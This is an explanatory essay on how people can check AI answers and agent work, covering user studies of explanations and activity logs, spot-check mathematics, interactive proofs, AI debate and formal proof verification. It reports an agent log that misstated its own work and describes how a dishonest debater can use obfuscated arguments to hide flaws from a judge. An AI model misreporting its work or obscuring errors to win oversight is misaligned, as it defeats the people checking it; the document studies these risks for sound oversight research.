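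In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with explanations from GPT-4o. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot study had got them wrong. A fictional assistant supplied the answers, half of them wrong. Each participant saw right and wrong answers presented in four ways: with an explanation, with three source links, with both, and with neither.

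| What came with the AI's answer | Participant correct when the AI was right | Participant correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Three source links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

An explanation by itself made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. The figures in the last column are low partly because the questions were chosen to have wrong answers that sounded more plausible than the right ones.

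Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants were right 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it did not, a significant difference. But they were right about 27% of the time with no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect, and people still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time. The three questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

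Neither experiment tested the long reasoning texts that newer models produce before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested these texts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who could follow the science but mostly could not solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

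| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". Their figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between accepting 54% and 47% of wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

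Participants judged answers less accurately when they felt they understood them. When they said the reasoning text had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. They most often found the one-sided arguments helpful in this way, though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

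In both studies, seeing arguments on both sides protected people best against the AI's wrong answers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, these arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 14 when the AI was right, compared with a one-sided explanation. With an AI that is right 78% of the time, readers would gain about five correct judgments per 100 claims and lose about 11. Debate had the same drawback when the AI was mostly accurate. Readers also had no way to settle a factual dispute between the two arguments. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, the AI's supporting argument repeated the invented rank and its opposing argument gave the true one, fifth.

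### Source passages and links

Source passages are primary evidence, so by Fok and Weld's argument, they should help more than explanations. When the AI in Si and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people who had only the passages were right 54% of the time, against 35% for those who had only the explanation. Overall, the passage group was right 73% of the time, about the same as the explanation group, but took two and a half times as long.

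When the AI was wrong, people given both the passages and the AI's verdict were 43% accurate, lower than people given the passages alone, although they took slightly longer. With 16 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Automation bias would also explain it, because the two groups had the same evidence and only one also saw a verdict.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links were the only addition that made people both more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Most of their answers were still wrong, even though the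 sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Links can affect readers who don't open them. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

People may also open links more often when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues first observed 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and these participants checked sources 64% of the time. In 11 cases they answered correctly after ChatGPT had answered wrongly, and in seven of those they had checked a source.

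Whether to show an explanation beside the links depends on whether an organisation cares more about average accuracy or about catching the AI's errors. If Kim and colleagues' participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both the explanation and the links, and 69% with links alone. But they would catch only 23% of the AI's errors with both, compared with 32% with links alone. If they accepted every answer, they would get 90% of questions right, well above their accuracy with either display.

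These results support half of Fok and Weld's argument. Explanations that readers could not check did little to help them catch errors, but checkable material was not enough either, since people with the Wikipedia passages still scored below the AI's 78%. Fok and Weld could reply that an explanation has to make verification easy, and that ten passages averaging 188 words each do not. That is fair, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because almost any failure could be blamed on the effort of checking. A stricter test would measure how long verification takes before anyone sees the AI's answer, and then predict which displays will help.

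### Activity logs of AI agents

An agent that works through dozens of web pages leaves a much longer log than a chatbot that answers one question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its display shows the plan, each action, a summary of each stage, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

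In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

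An activity log is the agent's account of its own work, and it can be wrong. One participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket in the browser, which was the primary evidence, held only two.

Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text and linked screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a flowchart can show that the agent opened the right page even when the agent misread it.

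In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of them wrong. The counts in the table are derived from the published averages.

| Measure | Ordinary display | Checklist linked to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
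| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary one. Their accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct results that participants had rejected with the ordinary display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Confidence among people who had missed an error rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval that just excludes zero.

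The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's log of its own work, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system meant to make checking less passive. The system uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent relied on, then reopens them as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent looked for the cheapest student flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the mistake and change the location directly on the page.

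Fourteen people from a university each completed eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the agent's answer and source links. The full log was available in both. Participants had to submit the right answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to correct its answer as well as reject it.

| Agent's answer | Correct submissions with ordinary display | Correct submissions with HANSEL |
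|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| All tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |

HANSEL leads by two submissions in each of the first two rows. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so the study does not establish that the system made people more accurate. HANSEL did cut the average time for a correct submission from 168 to 130 seconds and raise average confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven. Both differences were statistically significant.

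Participants saved time partly by looking at fewer pages. In half of the tasks they got right with HANSEL, they never left its display, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display. This is efficient when the display contains what they need, but it also means fewer of them looked for evidence the agent had not used.

Conditions in both experiments favoured careful checking. Participants knew that their job was to judge the agent's work, had about five minutes for each task and worked with a researcher present. They still failed to correct about a third of the agent's wrong answers with HANSEL, and missed nearly half with Microsoft's new display. One participant in the Microsoft study admitted to not paying attention when using such systems in everyday life.

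### What the display leaves out

The AI or its interface determines what reviewers see, as with the links in the agent's expense report, so omissions are harder to spot than misread records. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. The AI was right on 68% of these claims, compared with 80% of the others. Participants' accuracy on these claims also fell in every condition where they had help, and it fell sharply for those reading the passages.

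HANSEL has a similar limit. Agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, and HANSEL displayed 2.4 of them. It instructs the language model to discard plans that the agent abandoned. In a test on 96 tasks, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, missing about 29 of 211. But the annotators marked the pages needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. If the agent opened a page that pointed to a different answer and ignored it, the annotators might not have marked that page, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that users see the evidence against an answer.

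Working pages partly make up for this, because a user who changes a filter or runs a new search is redoing a small part of the investigation. HANSEL can also make it obvious when the agent answered from memory without consulting any page, because there is then no evidence to display.

Participants in the Microsoft studies were aware of the problem. One said they were trusting the agent to have searched completely, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Several valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. If the list includes the assumption that a family lives outside Washington, a reader can correct it if it is wrong. However, the list can include only the assumptions that the agent or its interface identifies, so it seems sensible that two participants grew suspicious when it was short or empty.

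In the expense example, the agent could attach a record of its searches for evidence that would clear the salesman, including the search terms, the number of emails searched and the emails it found but set aside. The manager could then repeat a search with different words. If the agent had searched only for "hotel approved", a search for "trade fair" might turn up the email it missed.

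## When can a few checks replace a full investigation?

If the manager repeats one of the agent's searches and finds nothing new, she has made one of thousands of possible checks. How much she learns depends on the kind of answer the agent gave. Some answers take a minute to check even if they took months to find, while others can contain an error that nobody will notice without going through the whole investigation.

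Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. A person working by hand might divide by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes fail, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone who receives the answer 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, no matter who found the factors or how. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is so much harder than checking them that the RSA encryption system relies on the difference.

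The two factors are a certificate, information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search. In the expense example, the email approving the salesman's hotel is a certificate that he had permission to stay there. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares supervising AI to two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can solve problems in P efficiently. For problems in NP, it can efficiently check a proposed solution, though finding one may be much harder. Supervision resembles NP when a person can recognise a good answer but not produce one.

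### Random spot checks

Many reports have no certificate for the whole, but consist of parts that a reader can check one at a time, such as receipts or table entries. Suppose a fraction f of the parts is wrong. A part picked at random is right with probability 1 − f, so k independent random checks all pass with probability

(1 − f)^k

If 20% of the parts are wrong, 14 checks have a 95.6% chance of finding at least one error.

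| Share of parts that are wrong | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

When errors are rare, a reader needs roughly 3 divided by f random checks for a 95% chance of finding one, where f is the share of items that are wrong. If one item in a 50-item report is wrong, f is 2% and the reader needs 149 checks, because random draws keep landing on items already checked. Reading all 50 takes less work and is certain to reach the error. Even without repeats, the reader must check 48 of the 50 items for a 95% chance, since checking k different items gives a k-in-50 chance of including the wrong one.

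Spot checks are therefore good at exposing careless work but will probably miss a rare mistake. The agent missed eight false claims among the 1,986 it did not flag. If the manager opened 14 of those receipts at random, she would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the eight. For a 95% chance, she would have to open about 620, which would take 31 hours, and she might still find only one.

The formula applies only if the manager picks at random from the complete list after the agent has finished its report. The 14 receipts the agent linked are not a random sample. An agent that could predict her choices could get those items right and neglect the rest. The 95% is the chance of catching a report with that many errors, not the chance that a report that passes is correct.

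### A test that covers every entry

Sometimes a single check can cover all the parts at once. The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a well-known example in 1977. Suppose an AI multiplies two large square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and reports the product C. Multiplying them again would repeat the whole calculation. Freivalds' test does this instead:

1. Pick a random column t of zeros and ones.
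2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t, and compare the two answers.

The answers always match if C is right, but match at most half the time if C is wrong. Suppose C has a wrong entry in its third column, and consider two choices of t that differ only in their third number. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the answers by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both choices. At least one choice of t in every such pair therefore exposes the mistake.

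Five runs of Freivalds' test for matrix products, each with a new random column, will all pass a wrong product at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If a 1,000-by-1,000 product has one wrong entry, a reader checking entries at random needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding it. Five runs of Freivalds' test have a slightly better chance of detecting the error, and they take about 1/67 of the arithmetic of an ordinary multiplication. For 20-by-20 matrices, five runs save only a quarter of the arithmetic.

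The test depends on the algebra of matrices, and nobody has an equivalent for a folder of receipts. If one of 2,000 receipts is forged, no random combination of them will reveal it.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Freivalds' test is a simple relative of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who asks questions and checks the replies. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace this ideal verifier with a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes:

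1. The model makes a claim, which stays fixed from then on.
2. The person asks for a detail, and checks the model's reply.
3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, a running score that started at 1 goes up.
4. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ (delta) is the risk of accepting a false claim that the person will tolerate. If the allowed number of rounds runs out first, the person rejects it.

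Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

In the formula, q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a properly done check, and c is the lowest probability that the person does the check properly. The formula assumes the worst case, that every botched check passes. In Freivalds' test, q is one half. If c is 99%, q̄ is 50.5%, so each pass nearly doubles the score. For a δ of 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes.

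Zhang and colleagues prove that a person who follows these rules accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. They also prove that the person accepts a true claim with probability at least equal to the product of a × c over all the rounds needed, where a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply. If a and c are both 99%, this minimum is about 90% after five rounds.

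More checks improve the first guarantee and weaken the second, since a true claim gets another chance to fail in every round. The person's effort also has to stretch further. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Freivalds' test on 20-by-20 matrices and a fixed budget of effort, aiming for at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. The table applies their formulas and parameters to three lengths of review:

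| Number of checks | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only the review with five checks is sure to meet both targets. In the same example, redoing the full multiplication misses the first target, because the person would slip 6.2% of the time and might then accept a wrong product. But Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how taxing the multiplication is. If they halve that figure, redoing the work accepts at most 3.4% of false products and at least 96.6% of true ones. It then meets both targets and is less likely than five checks to reject a true product.

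The theorems take q, c and a as given, so anyone using them must justify all three for the task at hand. For Freivalds' test, q comes from algebra. The person's reliability, c, is harder to establish because it must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model gives accurate details in a confusing form, so an average success rate from a user study would not be enough. Questions that only ask the model to explain itself add nothing to the score, because they have no known chance of exposing a false claim.

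Even with all three numbers, the method can be a poor choice. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser checking that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If one requirement fails, an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, and one who is 90% reliable needs 332. If four in five of the questions follow up on the conversation instead of coming at random from the list, the less reliable organiser needs 1,663. Reading all 100 requirements once would be enough for an organiser who makes no mistakes. At 90% reliability, one reading has a 10% chance of missing the failure, while two readings, or 200 checks, reduce that to 1% if their mistakes are independent.

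Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, with no prescribed checks and no people involved. On one set of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a long exchange of questions as equivalent to a set of checks.

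### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A second AI can point to where the first one went wrong, so the judge doesn't have to check at random. In theory, this lets a judge settle an enormous dispute by checking a single step, though experiments with debate have had mixed results.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes below 100, and her opponent, Bob, knows there are 25.

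1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99.
2. Bob says that the second count is wrong, and Alice must divide it in the same way.
3. After at most seven divisions they disagree about one number. Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime.
4. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against her.

The judge has added a few numbers and done one division. For a range of a million numbers, 20 rounds are enough. If two agents disagreed about the total value of the 2,000 expense claims, the manager could narrow the dispute to one receipt in 11 rounds.

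Irving and colleagues prove that debate of this kind can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an astronomical number of steps. They present the result as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best move. The judge must also understand the final step. If a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long comes down to one line of advanced algebra that the judge can't follow, the debaters must keep going until they reach something the judge can.

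In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other either accepts the whole record or points to a step that is wrong. The paper calculates that for s steps, the judge reads at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits (zeros or ones), with log₂(s) bits for the location of the disputed step and 3 for its result and two inputs. For a million steps, that is 23 bits. But one debater still has to write out all million steps, and the other has to know which one is wrong.

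### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which the honest side often could not find the wrong step. The dishonest debaters used "obfuscated arguments", long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

A fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. However many times the debaters divide the range, the part the judge finally examines will almost certainly contain no factor, as the dishonest debater claimed.

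Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument. Their physics examples are more worrying because they looked like honest arguments. A debater constructs one by picking a supporting claim that has a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then defending that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is relying on several false claims but doesn't know which ones they are.

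The judge can't automatically side with whoever alleges a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. They would if the argument is short, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. By the spot-check formula, a judge would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one bad step in 1,000.

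The theoretical paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a far more powerful opponent. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this by giving the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she gets their direction right, and she gains more from larger errors.

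A debater gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about six points, and after a third round to less than two.

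An honest Bob can hold his own, on average, against a dishonest Alice with computing power not much greater than hers. The bound on his work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, however, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, she must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε (epsilon) of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. (This ρ has nothing to do with error correlation.)

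For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. But in a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to certain failure. If an honest Alice can offer only such a chain, she may lose even if every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, but it is a serious restriction because many mathematical proofs and much working code depend on every step.

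*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the opponent with an interactive proof, so a single prover may be enough. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, both this work and formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by human judgment. The guarantees then don't cover cases where people misread the last step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper shows that an error can survive in a written proof. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

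### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants are designed to catch errors in mathematical proofs. In one of them, Lean, mathematicians or AI models write every definition and step in a formal language. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This catches even a single flawed step among a million, and nobody needs to know how the author found the proof.

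On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. *黎曼猜想证明获认证* ("Riemann hypothesis proof certified"; Liu, 2026) gives an estimate of more than 250,000 pages for the proof as ordinary text, which would take over 13 years to read at 50 pages a day.

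It took the people who work on Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, one day to confirm the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
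4. Several proof checkers, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The last point guards against a bug in any one checker. Only the first requires an understanding of number theory, and it concerns a short statement rather than 17 million lines. Nobody had to repeat the search. Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without studying the proof, though they will have to study it to learn why.

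Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what people meant, because Lean can't check this. Suppose the coding agent that misread the company's hotel limit also proved that its software flags every bill over £150. The proof would be valid, but the software would still wrongly flag a £300 bill for three nights at £100 each. Experts had good reason to get the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis right, since mathematicians have worked on the problem for more than a century. A company's travel policy has far fewer readers, and the agent that writes the program may also write the formal statement.

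### Claims that nothing was missed

Few verdicts about the world can have a proof like this, and it is especially hard to prove that an investigator missed nothing. The manager can confirm that an email approves the hotel by reading that email, but she generally has to read every email to confirm that none does. The same is true of the numbers at the start of this section. One multiplication confirms that 8,633 has factors, but confirming by division that 8,641 has none requires trying all 24 primes up to 89.

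A few checks can sometimes replace a full investigation, but they need something the agent's report can't supply by itself, such as a theorem, a reliable ordering or the bank's own records. Mathematicians have fast tests for prime numbers that make the divisions unnecessary. In an alphabetical register, two neighbouring entries are enough to show that a name which would fall between them is absent. If the company's bank paid out exactly what the 2,000 claims add up to, the folder is probably not missing a paid claim, though the match wouldn't show that the claims are honest.

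An opponent can also help by looking for evidence against the verdict. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who says that Alaska is the best place for a holiday. No list of Alaska's attractions can prove this, but an opponent can refute it by naming one better place. Similarly, if a second agent finds an overlooked email, the manager can check it in a minute. If the agent finds nothing, how much she learns depends on how well it searched.

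If she has neither a shortcut nor a good opponent, she can still check a random sample to estimate the most the agent is likely to have missed. Suppose she opens 300 of the 1,986 unflagged receipts at random and finds them all honest. She can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged claims, or about 20, are false. The checks would take her 15 hours, and that upper limit would still be more than twice the number of false claims the agent actually missed.

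## How much checking is worth its cost?

The manager could open 300 receipts to estimate how many false claims the agent missed, but that would take her 15 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how quickly she can find its errors and what an undiscovered error would cost. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these quantities in a model that gives the best number of minutes to spend checking.

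### The best checking time

Suppose an AI drafts a one-page brief with figures from company accounts, and a person checks it before sending it to a client. The model uses four numbers:

- q is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of work for whoever has to deal with it.

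If the draft contains an error, the probability of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With a κ of 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 15-minute check finds 95%. The formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s. It assumes that an error not found after 10 minutes is as likely to be found in the next minute as it was in the first.

An extra minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. Let R be 10 minutes and c be 600, so that finding an error saves 590 minutes. If the AI is wrong in 5% of drafts, the first minute has about a 1% chance of revealing an error (5% divided by κ), and therefore saves about 5.9 minutes. Later minutes save less, because earlier ones have already found some of the errors. After V minutes, the next one saves about

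q · e^(−V/κ) · (c − R)/κ

At the start of the check, V is zero, and this is more than one minute only if q is above κ/(c − R). Below that threshold, checking does not pay at all. In this example the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is the point at which the next minute saves exactly one minute:

V = κ · ln(q ÷ threshold)

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts sent out with an error |
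|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, it is worth spending about nine minutes checking each draft. This reduces the average time lost per draft from 30 minutes to 14.4, including the check itself, the repairs and the errors that the check misses.

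Surprisingly, the last column shows that above the threshold, a more accurate AI saves time but does not reduce escaped errors. The checker stops once the remaining risk falls to 0.85%, and with a better AI the risk starts closer to that level. Replacing an AI that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but clients receive just as many faulty briefs.

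Making errors easier to find does reduce escapes. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would halve to 0.42%, and the best check for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would shorten from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that an AI's answers should be easy to verify.

### When nobody knows what an error costs

The harm from an escaped error, measured in minutes, is often the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Lijo suggests calculating its break-even value by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 0.245 more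 wrong answers each on average, so using the AI made sense only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes.

The same division works for the expense claims. Reading the 1,986 unflagged claims would take 99 hours and reveal eight false ones, if the manager judged them all correctly. Reading them makes sense only if catching one false claim is worth more to the company than about 12 hours of the manager's work.

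The person who checks may not bear the full cost of an escaped error. Suppose a worker bears only a tenth of it, or 60 minutes. The worker's threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so the worker would not check an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a related model that workers whose costs differ from their employer's can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias.

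### Trusting the AI too much or too little

The checker also needs to know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the true rate is 9%, and three people hold different beliefs about it:

| Believed error rate | Checking time | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts | Average total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (ten times too low) | 0.3 minutes | 85 | 51.2 minutes |
| 9% (correct) | 11.8 minutes | 8.5 | 17.7 minutes |
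| 90% (ten times too high) | 23.3 minutes | 0.8 | 24.7 minutes |

Believing the AI is ten times more reliable than it is adds 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 minutes for believing it is ten times less reliable. Too much caution wastes some minutes on every draft, but each missed error adds ten hours of work. The over-trusting worker still looks the most efficient, because the time recorded for checking leaves out the repairs other people make later.

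Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of distrust, but that advice depends on the AI being fairly unreliable. With these numbers, if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 3% of drafts, tenfold distrust loses more time than tenfold over-trust. At a true error rate of 2%, tenfold distrust loses 7 minutes per draft, while tenfold over-trust loses 2.5.

A single success may undo the caution that people feel after an AI fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people overseeing an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

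### How many audits before checking can stop

An organisation can stop checking only if it has good evidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it must thoroughly audit 352 drafts and find no errors. The figure of 352 comes from the formula for spot checks within one verdict, applied to whole drafts.

Even an AI that is wrong half as often as the threshold allows has only a 22% chance of passing the test. If each audit takes 20 minutes, long enough to find 98% of errors when κ is 5, the test takes 117 hours. The result applies only to the AI and the kind of task tested. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that it may no longer hold with a new model version or a new set of prompts.

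### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two predictions of the model in an experiment with 540 AI sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. On those terms, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

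The model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it did check more as the rate rose, but in 96% of the reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It made no lookups in three-quarters of the reviews at an error rate of 2%, and all nine in every review at 10% and above.

Lijo then tested over-trust on 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer passed no wrong figures. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and passed a wrong figure in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). Based on the times given in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

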